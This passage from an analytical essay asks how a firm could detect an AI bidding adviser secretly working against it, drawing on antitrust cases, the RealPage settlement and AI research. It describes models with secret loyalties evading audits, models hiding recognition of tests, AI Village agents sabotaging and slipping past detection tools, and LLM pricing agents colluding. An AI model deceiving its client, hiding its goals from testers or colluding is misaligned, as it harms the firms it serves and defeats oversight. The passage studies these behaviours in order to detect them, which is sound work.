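The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the defendants, asked whether gas stations that used Excel with the same pricing formulas would also be breaking the law. The Third Circuit answered that competitors use spreadsheets separately, whereas Cendyn's program allegedly collected confidential data from all of them and used it to generate prices for each. The court quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, whose test is that if a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell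 them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

The guests still have to prove their claims. Santoni (2026) reported on October 5, in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, that the hotels had failed to get the Third Circuit to reconsider.

### Why the same software led to different results

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
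| **Adoption** | Separately, from 2004 to 2014 | From 2004 to 2018, with all hotels using it by mid-2018 |
| **Confidential data** | No claim that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another | Cendyn allegedly processed competitors' data together |
| **Following of recommendations** | Allegedly 90%, with permission needed to override | Allegedly 90%, with permission needed to override and a score for doing so |
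| **Agreement among the hotels** | Guests dropped the claim on appeal | Guests inferred it from parallel conduct and plus factors |
| **Result** | Dismissal upheld in August 2025 | Case revived in July 2026 |

Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says they do. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see only a potential conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the decisions as largely reconcilable, because the plaintiffs made different allegations and relied on different legal theories. The Third Circuit judges don't settle the matter, since they cite *Gibson* only in footnotes and never discuss the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

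Arnold & Porter is persuasive about the data and the alleged agreement. Bea did not have to consider either, but he said both could matter. The firm also suggests that the Atlantic City hotels followed the software more closely, but this explains less because both groups of guests alleged 90% acceptance and restrictions on overrides, although only the Atlantic City guests mentioned scores. As Bea pointed out, a high acceptance rate may just mean that hotels trust the advice or find it convenient.

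The different results also don't show that Cendyn treated data differently in the two cities. It may have pooled hotels' data in both, in neither or in only one. The Las Vegas guests didn't allege pooling, and the Atlantic City guests have alleged it but not yet proved it.

*Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California case about apartment rents, did reach discovery. The judge then ruled for the defendants without a trial because the software did not combine competitors' non-public data to suggest prices, according to *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, by Bershteyn, Kreiner and colleagues at Skadden, the law firm that represents Caesars in both hotel cases. Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), also finds that courts have dismissed cases in which plaintiffs did not or could not allege that the software relied on pooled confidential data.

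### The RealPage settlement

The US government's case against RealPage, which sells software for setting apartment rents, led to detailed rules on what a common vendor may do with competitors' data. The Justice Department's complaint against the company and six landlords, in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleged that RealPage collected data from competing landlords every day, including rents from signed leases and future vacancies, and used the combined data to recommend prices to each. A manager at Greystar, one of the landlords, testified that she understood competitors' data went into a single pool.

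RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that there was no trial and that RealPage did not admit to the allegations, so the settlement isn't a court's finding about what the law requires.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the settlement bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using competing landlords' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease.

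A similar distinction applies to an AI model's context and weights. Under comparable rules, B's instance could not read A's current price, but the vendor could train the next model on A's old bids. A 12-month delay would not by itself stop retraining from raising prices in the way Cao and Hu describe, because a model can learn the same thing from old results. But the settlement also restricts RealPage's use of rental prices in training.

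The settlement also addresses a problem that separating data wouldn't solve. When an apartment building has too little rental history, RealPage's software can substitute data from another building or an artificial demand curve that contains no non-public data. The settlement forbids RealPage from using the same substitute for competing buildings with different owners in one local market. The Justice Department says this removes a way for their prices to become aligned. Because an artificial curve reveals no confidential data, the concern is a common cause of similar prices. Two firms that use the same AI model share far more than a demand curve. But the department tailored these terms to RealPage and the rental industry, and they don't bind AI vendors in general.

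Other terms limit the software's influence on landlords. RealPage must not make it hard to reject a recommended rent, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, a period the department can extend by up to 18 months.

Bershteyn and colleagues report that a number of states and cities have also passed laws to curb the use of outside vendors' algorithms to set rents. California added provisions on algorithms to its general antitrust statute, so its rules apply beyond housing.

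### What carries over to a double agent

A and B bought their advisers separately and keep their data apart, so their situation is similar to that of the Las Vegas hotels. Their use of the same model doesn't show that they conspired, even though A's manager knows about it.

If their instances could read the same memory, the firms would look more like the Atlantic City hotels. But those hotels allegedly shared data deliberately, knowing that their competitors were doing the same and that they would all benefit. In an ordinary leak, A's managers don't know that B's instance can read their price, and A loses a contract because of it. A court could reasonably suspect an agreement if both firms found out about the shared memory and kept using it because it helped them avoid undercutting each other.

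A test based on pooled data would also miss instances of the same AI that coordinate by guessing what a copy will do. A court that found no exchange of data could reasonably clear the two firms of sharing information, but their AI advisers might still be coordinating.

Courts need to take even more care with acts against self-interest. In a single tender, a firm that loses on purpose for a cartel can look just like one whose adviser has betrayed it, but the cartel member expects something in return later.

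Suppose A and B bid for two similar contracts. The first would cost A $40 million and B $41 million to carry out, and the second would cost A $41 million and B $40 million. If they compete with the usual 10% mark-up, each wins the contract on which it has lower costs and earns $4 million.

Now suppose A and B secretly agree to take turns winning, starting with B. A bids $50 million, intending to lose, and B wins at $49.2 million, a 20% mark-up on its costs. In the second tender they swap roles, and A wins at $49.2 million.

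Finally, suppose there is no such agreement, but both advisers secretly work for the steel supplier, whose steel A refuses and B accepts. A's adviser persuades A to bid $46 million for the first contract, so B wins it at $45.1 million. B then wins the second contract at $44 million, as it would have anyway.

| | A's total profit | B's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | $4m | $4m |
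| Secret agreement to take turns | $8.2m | $8.2m |
| Double agent for the steel supplier | $0 | $8.1m |

A bids too high for the first contract in both the cartel and the double-agent case. A more than makes up for this in the second tender under the cartel, but gets nothing in return from the double agent unless it starts accepting the supplier's steel. A's managers should therefore check over several tenders whether anything compensated the firm for its losses. B's profits are almost identical in the two cases, so they would not help an investigator tell the cases apart.

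The other plus factors would also involve different parties. In a cartel, A and B have the motive, and investigators look for contact between their managers. With a double agent, the steel supplier has the motive, and any contact is between the AI instances.

The greatest difference is that antitrust plaintiffs have to show an agreement among the clients, which the Third Circuit describes as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A's managers made no such commitment if they believed $46 million was the best bid, and B's managers may not have known about the scheme either. In Ohlhausen's example, Bob tells everyone how to price, and they can all profit from his advice. A double agent is more like a Bob who learns both firms' plans and lies to one of them. If the supplier had paid an employee of the vendor to plant the loyalty, those two would have an agreement,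 but A would be its victim.

The hotel cases concern what the hotels knew and did, so they leave open whether a court might treat coordination between two AI agents as an agreement between their clients. The question could matter a great deal to A. A buyer who saw that A had abandoned its usual 10% mark-up and lost to a firm with higher costs might well accuse A of losing the tender on purpose. A would then have to defend itself against a charge of helping B, even though A's own adviser had made it lose the contract.

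## Testing the two explanations by experiment

A's managers can learn more about their adviser by giving it tasks and seeing what it does, without waiting to lose another tender. But a result supports one explanation over the other only if it is more likely under that explanation. Matching mark-ups and narrow losses are weak evidence of disloyalty, because both are common with loyal advisers too.

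### How far a result should change A's mind

Suppose an investigator whom both firms trust puts one false document in A's files. It is a quote from Tarnholt, a steel mill that doesn't exist, for $1 million less than the steel supplier charges. Tarnholt appears nowhere in B's files or on the internet. A few days later, B's instance mentions Tarnholt.

The investigator started with rough probabilities, invented for this example: 98.9% for ordinary shared supply, 1% for a leak and 0.1% for a coordinated double agent. She left out unlinked disloyalty because, without a link, the name could reach B's instance only by accident, as in ordinary shared supply. She put the probability of such an accident at 0.001. If there was a leak or a double agent, she put the probability of the name turning up at 0.3, because linked instances wouldn't pass on every fact.

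Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation. She multiplies its old probability by the probability of the result under that explanation, then divides by the total for all three. For a leak, this gives

(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.989 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.3) = 0.003 / 0.004289 ≈ 70%

After the test, the probability of a double agent is only 7%. A leak is still ten times as likely, because the decoy was equally likely to turn up whether there was a leak or a double agent.

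Next, both advisers argue against Tarnholt. Each tells its client that the mill delivers late, a claim with no basis in either firm's files, and recommends the supplier's more expensive steel. A loyal adviser could make that mistake, so the investigator gives this behavior a probability of 0.02 under ordinary shared supply or a leak, and 0.5 under a double agent.

| Explanation | Before the test | Probability of the decoy turning up | After the decoy | Probability of its use against the clients | After both results |
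|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared supply | 98.9% | 0.001 | 23% | 0.02 | 9% |
| Leak | 1% | 0.3 | 70% | 0.02 | 26% |
| Coordinated double agent | 0.1% | 0.3 | 7% | 0.5 | 65% |

The second result is 25 times as likely with a double agent as with a leak, which is enough to outweigh the ten-to-one odds in favor of a leak.

The conclusion still depends heavily on the starting probability. If the investigator had initially put the probability of a double agent at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, her final figure would have been about 16%. If B's instance had never mentioned Tarnholt in the first test, the probability would have fallen only from 0.1% to 0.07%, because she expected linked instances not to mention it 70% of the time.

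### Swapping the client's identity

The simplest test needs only A's own account. A's staff write one realistic request and send it many times, each time to a new instance, changing only the client's name. They can also vary the steel supplier's name while keeping every price and grade the same. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't see the names. If the adviser keeps recommending the supplier over a mill with identical terms, it is responding to the name.

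If the answers don't change, A can rule out a large bias tied to those names in that kind of request, but not a link between instances, because each instance in this test works alone.

The test needs more requests than A's staff might expect. Suppose the adviser normally gives bad advice 5% of the time, and they want to notice if the rate is 10% for one client. The number of requests per client is roughly

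n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 5% from 7.5% would take nearly 1,470 requests per client.

Each question must be a separate request. In his pricing experiment, Lee treated each 200-period run as a single observation because a market's profits in one stretch of 50 periods were very similar to its profits in the next. Similarly, 430 questions in one long conversation would provide much less evidence than 430 questions each put to a new instance.

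### The DeepSeek-R1 study

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran a test of this kind on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and described it in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 wordings of the instructions and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Some wordings identified the client, for instance as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and others added no detail. Another AI model then scored the security of the code. On 85 responses that a human also scored, the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

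R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when they described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline. R1's code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

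R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some refusals, R1 planned the task in detail in its reasoning before declining. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so a filter in those products can't explain the refusals.

The Tibet result alone is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Each wording received 250 responses, but reliably distinguishing 19% from 27.2% takes about 410 per group. If the baseline also had 250, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 120 wordings compared against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if wording had no effect. The stronger evidence is that the effect appeared for several groups that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

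But even a real effect doesn't show that anyone wanted those clients to have insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write such code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which could have made its work worse in general. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

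The study also involved no rivals and no contact between instances. If R1 advised a Tibetan company and its competitor, the Tibetan company might get worse code. That would be a good reason to choose another model, but it wouldn't show that the two instances were working together.

Models can also respond to a client's identity in ways that have no obvious political or commercial purpose. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 35,000 programs that two models wrote for developers with 18 backgrounds. The prompts described a developer's nationality, gender and experience, none of which mattered to the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct 1.54 percentage points less often on average when the prompt included a background than when it didn't. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy improved by 3.4% to 5.7% for every background. Security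 flaws showed no systematic pattern.

Every description helped GPT-OSS, so a tester who compared a prompt naming one client with a prompt naming none might conclude that the model favored that client. A's staff should compare A's name with the names of similar firms, including a few invented ones. CrowdStrike's list had some neutral descriptions, such as "based in the USA", but its main figure uses the baseline with no trigger words.

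### Planting decoy facts

A decoy like Tarnholt can reveal a leak that an identity swap would miss. The tester gives a false but harmless detail to A's instance only, then checks whether B's instance mentions it or acts on it. If it does, and the detail is hard to guess, coincidence is a poor explanation.

The tester should choose the decoy with a random-number generator rather than ask the same model to invent it. Lee's small Gemini agents all opened at the same price, so B's instance might come up with the same "random" figure as A's without seeing it. If the generator picks one of 1,000 equally plausible figures, B's instance has a 1-in-1,000 chance of guessing the decoy in a single try.

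In its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit says it investigated Perplexity, which sells an AI answer engine, by creating a decoy post that only Google's search engine could crawl. Reddit says Perplexity's product was repeating the post's contents within hours, and argues that Perplexity or the scraping companies Reddit is suing must have copied the post from Google's search results.

PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* reports Perplexity's reply that it has never trained AI models on content. But a product can retrieve a post and put it in a model's context without training, and Reddit's complaint says Perplexity's product works this way. The speed also suggests retrieval. None of this is a court's finding, and Reddit's account does not establish which of the companies did the copying.

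Reddit's test was about how information travelled, and a decoy in A's files would likewise leave the adviser's goal unknown. The name might not even have passed between the advisers. An employee at A could have mentioned Tarnholt to someone at B, who then typed it into B's adviser. To check for this, the investigator could put a second decoy name in a paper file that A's staff can read but A's instance can't. If both names reach B, people are probably passing them on.

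A clean result also has several possible explanations. The route may be open only at certain times, or B's instance may have read the decoy and ignored it. It may also have used the figure without repeating it, for example by advising B to bid slightly less. Before trusting a clean result, the investigator should put a decoy in a store that both test accounts can read and confirm that the method detects it. Even a well-run decoy test can't detect instances that coordinate by guessing.

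### Changing one side's model or cutting shared memory

A can also change its own set-up and see whether its results improve. The table shows what A should expect from each change made alone.

| Cause of A's losses | Cut shared memory, keep the model | Change A's model, keep the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | No change | Depends on how good the new model is |
| Leak | Losses fall | Losses continue |
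| Unlinked disloyalty | Losses continue | Losses fall, unless the new model has the same goal |
| Double agent linked by the memory | A's adviser has to guess B's plans, so its sabotage is less precise | A's adviser stops working against it, but B's may still read its price |

A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the change with everything else that happened that year. Economists handle this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at a comparison firm from the change at A:

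effect = (A after − A before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose a narrow loss is one by less than 2% of the price. A narrowly loses 12% of its tenders in the year before it cuts the shared memory, and 5% in the year after. C, a similar builder in another region, changes nothing, and its rate of narrow losses falls from 9% to 6%. The estimated effect of cutting the shared memory is (5 − 12) − (6 − 9) = −4 percentage points. The other three points of A's improvement probably came from the market.

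B would be a bad comparison because, if the two firms' advisers are linked, cutting the link also changes B's results.

The calculation depends on parallel trends, the assumption that A's rate would have moved as C's did if A had changed nothing. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) also lists an assumption of no anticipation, meaning that a planned change has no effect before it happens. A disloyal instance of an AI adviser could violate this assumption if emails about the change are in its context. It might behave well for the last few months before the change, which would make the change look less effective than it was.

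*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends several checks when parallel trends are in doubt, including plotting the two groups' earlier results, working out whether that plot could have revealed a problem, and testing how much the answer would change if the trends had differed. If A has several offices, it could also switch them one by one in random order. *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (2024) builds its estimates for this design from pairs of units and periods, including pairs in which only one unit has switched. A's offices would be better comparisons for one another than another company would be, unless the offices share a memory store.

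A tester can measure an effect correctly and still infer the wrong cause. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, the agents had no hidden link, yet most of the price increase disappeared when one agent saw less of its competitor's past prices. Giving one firm a smaller model barely changed the price increase. A tester would be wrong to treat the first result as proof of secret contact, or the second as proof that the model didn't matter.

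Changing the model can also change how the whole market behaves. In Lee's experiment, prices stabilized in at least 14 of 20 runs in every market without the small GPT model, but in at most 5 of 20 in any market with it. If A switched to that model, prices might start to drift for reasons unrelated to its old adviser. Results also vary by chance. With the same instructions and models, half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price and half settled well above it. A firm that switches only once therefore can't tell whether a price change came from the switch or from chance.

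The new model may also have the old one's tendencies. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers. It showed largely the same political biases as R1, often more strongly.

### Comparing the results with independent advice

For each tender, A could ask a human estimator or another vendor's model to recommend a bid before anyone sees the regular adviser's recommendation. Once the buyer opens the bids, A can work out what each recommendation would have earned. In the double-agent example, A would have earned $4 million more by following an independent recommendation of $44 million than by following the adviser's recommendation of $46 million.

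A should average these differences over many tenders and check whether the adviser does worse than the independent one mainly where the steel supplier gained from A's loss, as a double agent would. If the adviser does just as well everywhere, A can be fairly confident that it isn't losing much money to any hidden goal.

The comparison assumes that B would have bid $45.1 million whatever A did. If the two instances are linked, B's instance might have reacted to a lower bid from A. The independent adviser might also use information that isn't in A's files, such as the buyer's habit of rejecting the lowest bid. A loyal AI adviser would then look worse than it is. Using another vendor's model as the independent adviser costs less than hiring an estimator, but that model may share the AI adviser's mistakes.

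This test measures what A cares about, but the evidence comes in slowly. A firm that bids for 40 contracts a year would need almost 11 years to collect 430 results, and by then it would have changed models many times. Simulated tenders avoid this delay, but a model may behave differently in a simulation.

### False alarms

A statistically significant result can still leave a double agent very unlikely. Suppose a test has 80% power and a 5% significance level, and the starting probability that a firm has a double agent is 0.1%. Out of 100,000 firms, 100 would have a double agent. The test would detect 80 of them and falsely flag about 5,000 other firms, so a firm with a positive result would have only a 1.6% chance of having a double agent. That is enough to justify a second, different test before anyone accuses the vendor.

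People and AI models looking for betrayal can also find patterns in almost anything. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a sabotage game in the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work together in a group chat. Twelve agents were building a computer game. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur that day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the computer game, while the others could call up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect.

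GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the white space of a script by GPT-5. The other agents agreed and voted GPT-5 out unanimously. GPT-5 apologized, although it was never a saboteur.

A six-sided die gave each agent about a 17% chance of being a saboteur on a given day. The white space should hardly have raised that figure for GPT-5, because an agent that searches long enough can probably find a similar pattern in innocent code. The unanimous vote added little evidence, since the other agents were following DeepSeek-V3.2 and had discovered nothing themselves. A's managers would make a similar mistake if they asked five instances of one model to inspect the adviser's work and counted the answers as five separate opinions.

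Incompetence also caused suspicion. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported a die roll that never happened, and Gemini 2.5 made errors when reviewing code. Tekofsky says that more capable agents can mistake such errors for sabotage. A's managers can guard against misreading errors this way by writing down, before they look at the results, which outcomes would count as evidence and how often a loyal adviser would produce them.

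The questions can produce a false alarm. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician. When an automated tester knew both the politician's name and the conditions that triggered the behavior, it got loyal-looking responses in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main trained models. But it also got them in 70% of conversations with the smallest model without this training. A's staff should therefore put the same questions to a model they have no reason to suspect.

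### Loyalties that appear only in narrow conditions

Lamerton and Roger's models acted on their loyalty to a politician in about 70% of conversations that met the right conditions. Five standard questioning methods never exposed the loyalty when testers didn't know which politician the model favored, even if they knew the conditions. When testers knew the name, the best method succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on any model.

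Swapping names worked better once the testers knew all the details. In one set of tests on the mid-sized model, 18% of the responses showed the loyalty when the prompts named the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. So A could miss a loyalty to the steel supplier if it swapped only its own name with B's. Its staff would need to suspect the supplier already, or try a long list of companies that might benefit, and a longer list would produce more false alarms.

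A saboteur can also learn what the testers are looking for. Agents in the AI Village built tools that scanned new code for words related to eggs. Claude Opus 4.6 got past them by adding an egg as a shape instead of a word. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only agents to deceive the rest, and each succeeded on a second attempt after learning from earlier failures. An adviser with persistent memory could learn from failed attempts in the same way.

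### Models that notice a test

A disloyal model could pass all of these tests by behaving well whenever it recognized one. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They often measure it by how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but this can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

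Later models don't all continue that decline. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluation significantly more than the company's earlier models did. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no clear pattern to the research tasks that led a preview version of Opus 4.5 to mention testing, so testers can't prevent this just by avoiding a few subjects.

Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions, 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages, and 0.2% of its answers to a set of simulated workplace scenarios. The last figure may be too low, because the original Qwen model had mentioned an evaluation in 13.5% of its answers to those scenarios.

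They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity with three families of methods, but none worked reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems more encouraging, since simple classifiers could use the internal activity of all six models studied to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But separating two kinds of prompt is easier than determining whether a model took a particular prompt for a test, and the two kinds may also differ in style or subject.

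It is less clear how much models change their behavior after noticing that they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues describe one study in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic found some concerning hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but apparently only modest effects on its behavior.

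A test is much weaker if the adviser recognizes even some of the test requests. Suppose a disloyal adviser gives A bad advice 10% of the time, compared with the normal 5%, but recognizes half the test requests and answers those normally. The rate in the test falls to 7.5%, and A needs nearly 1,470 requests per group instead of 430. If the adviser recognizes every test request, no number is enough. A's staff can make recognition less likely by using old tender documents, sending the requests through their usual accounts, mixing them with real work and keeping the test plan out of any file the adviser can read.

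### Clients that see only one side

A's managers can run the identity swap by themselves and compare their adviser with an independent one. But they can't see what B's instance recommends, so they can't complete a decoy test or find out whether bad advice to A came with unusually convenient advice to B. B's managers have less reason to investigate because they are winning.

A could open a second account and pose as a rival bidder. If the leak comes from a store that every customer's instance can read, the decoy may turn up in that account. But this test would miss a store that connects only the real accounts of A and B, and a double agent has no reason to coordinate over a tender that nobody will win.

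The firms could instead compare their files directly, but then each would see the other's costs and planned bids. A court could see that exchange as part of a price-fixing scheme, particularly if prices later went up. The firms would be safer giving both sets of advice to an outside investigator, who could plant the decoys and tell each firm only whether its information had reached the other.

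## What records, reasoning traces and audits can show

An investigator who sees the advice given to both firms still has to infer how it came about. Records from inside the system can sometimes show this more directly. They are good evidence of whether information passed between A's and B's instances, but much weaker evidence of what either instance was trying to achieve.

### The vendor's records

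If A's price reached B's instance through a memory store, the store's permissions would show which accounts could read it, and its access log would show which accounts did and when. A log of each instance's outgoing requests would show whether it wrote to a web page or any other outside location. If the two accounts share no memory store and complete logs show no exchange, an investigator can largely rule out that the instances passed information through storage or messages.

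The same records can't rule out that an instance guessed what a copy would do, or show why an adviser recommended $46 million instead of $44 million. A disloyal instance that uses only its own client's files can leave the same access log as a loyal one.

A's text could also reach B's adviser through training, but the two largest American vendors of such models rule this out by default for business customers. OpenAI's developer documentation states that since March 2023 the company has not trained on data sent through its API, the service that connects customers' software to a model, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid training on customers' content, but its *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who turn on a setting that allows it. Whether A's bids can enter training therefore depends on A's own setting, which its managers can check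 without B's help. If A pays for a custom model trained on its past bids, OpenAI promises that no other customer can use it.

These promises protect whoever signed the contract. Suppose A and B both subscribe to a bid-writing product whose maker buys Claude from Anthropic. The maker is Anthropic's customer, and A and B are the maker's users. Under the commercial terms, everything the two firms type counts as the maker's content. Whether B's adviser can read A's files depends on how the maker built the product and what it promised each firm.

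An investigator should look first at features that store data. In OpenAI's API, conversations, uploaded files and searchable document collections can remain until the customer deletes them. If the bid-writing company runs both firms' advisers from one account, a badly configured collection could serve both advisers. Information could also pass through connected tools, since OpenAI notes that data sent to outside services fall under those services' own policies.

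Other records expire quickly. OpenAI normally keeps API customers' requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A public buyer can easily take longer than that to award a contract, and the agents' wiki messages also went unnoticed for more than 30 days.

Some customers arrange for the vendor to keep nothing, which protects their figures but also removes evidence. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the two companies' policies diverged in August. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' retention if they wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to monitor its most advanced models for misuse without keeping customers' content. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic does not train on the retained data and logs any human access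 to it.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction, announcing in September a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promises eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system is ready. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer receives full alerts and OpenAI learns only their category and severity. Under either design, A and B would each hold their own records, and the vendor might hold neither set.

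Contract terms also don't prove that a system works as promised. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* mentions regular security audits by independent third parties. These audits can test whether one customer can open another's files, but they aren't designed to detect whether the model favors a steel supplier.

### What the written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace is the only record in which a guess about a copy might appear. A's adviser might write that a copy advising B would recommend 10%, so A should bid 15% above cost in order to lose. A's managers would then need little more evidence of coordination.

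A trace that mentions no disloyal motive is much less informative than one that does. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models were given hints and mentioned using them less than 20% of the time. If a disloyal adviser revealed its real motive in 20% of its traces, it would still produce a clean trace 80% as often as a loyal one. Twenty clean traces might be little more informative than one, because an adviser that leaves out its motive once may leave it out every time.

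Lee and Park's own experiment, released in September 2026, tested whether a regulator could detect collusion from reasoning traces. They used a pricing market like the one in Fish and colleagues' study, with 300 rounds and the same model running every firm. They ran nine models in two-firm markets and eight of those in three-firm markets as well. In each round, an agent saw its own and its competitors' last prices and its total profit so far, then wrote out its reasoning and set a price. Every agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit, and in half the runs the instructions included a reminder that lowering the price might increase sales.

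The table gives results for six of the models. A profit score of 0 means the firms earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned the monopoly profit. The last two columns, which come from the two-firm markets, compare the traces with what the agents did.

| Model | Profit score, two firms | Profit score, three firms | Match between stated and actual influences (1 is perfect) | Mismatch between stated and actual attitude (0 is none) |
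|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. In a typical three-firm run, Sonnet's agents settled near the monopoly price of about 2.00 within 20 rounds. GPT-5's agents went through a price war, but their prices recovered to above the competitive price of about 1.37.

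The two-firm scores are probably too high. Lee and Park use 0.183 as each firm's competitive profit and 0.316 as its monopoly profit, but the prices and demand rule they describe give about 0.223 and 0.337. If the simulation followed that rule, Sonnet 4.5 would score about 0.79 and GPT-5 about 0.30. Both would still be above zero, and the three-firm figures don't have this problem.

Lee and Park measured the match in influences by checking whether the factors an agent discussed, such as its competitor's last price, were the ones that statistically predicted its behavior. GPT-5 scored highest of all nine models. Its reasoning described the real influences on its prices, but those prices were still too high. A check for false explanations would not detect harmful conduct that an agent describes accurately. For example, an agent might truthfully write that it is keeping its price up because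 its competitor is doing the same.

The attitude measure compared how often an agent's reasoning sounded competitive, cooperative or neutral with how often the agent priced below, above or close to its competitor's last price. The five models with the largest mismatches all earned less than the competitive profit on average. A regulator who treated mismatches as a warning sign would therefore have started with the firms that were undercutting each other. The measure also cannot detect steady monopoly pricing, because two agents that both charge the monopoly price every round count as neutral.

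Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion. Their experiment supports that, but not the stronger claim in their subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. They tested whether reasoning traces matched behavior, not whether a careful reader could find collusion in them. They acknowledge that a regulator could have detected the Claude models' collusion by reading their cooperative reasoning.

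These agents were also following their firms' instructions and had no obvious reason to hide anything, whereas a double agent would. Lee and Park suggest testing an agent's explanation by asking what it would do in hypothetical circumstances. A's managers could give a new instance the same files, changed only to say that A had accepted the supplier's steel. If the recommended mark-up fell from 15% to 10% but the trace cited market conditions both times, the managers would have good reason to doubt the explanation. However, an adviser that recognized the test could give the same answer both times.

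### Audits for hidden goals

Auditors can also question a model to find out whether it has an undisclosed goal. Lamerton and Roger could measure how well this works for secret loyalties because they knew which loyalties their models had. They tested Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and varied how much the auditors knew across five levels.

| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
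|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The goal might be a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
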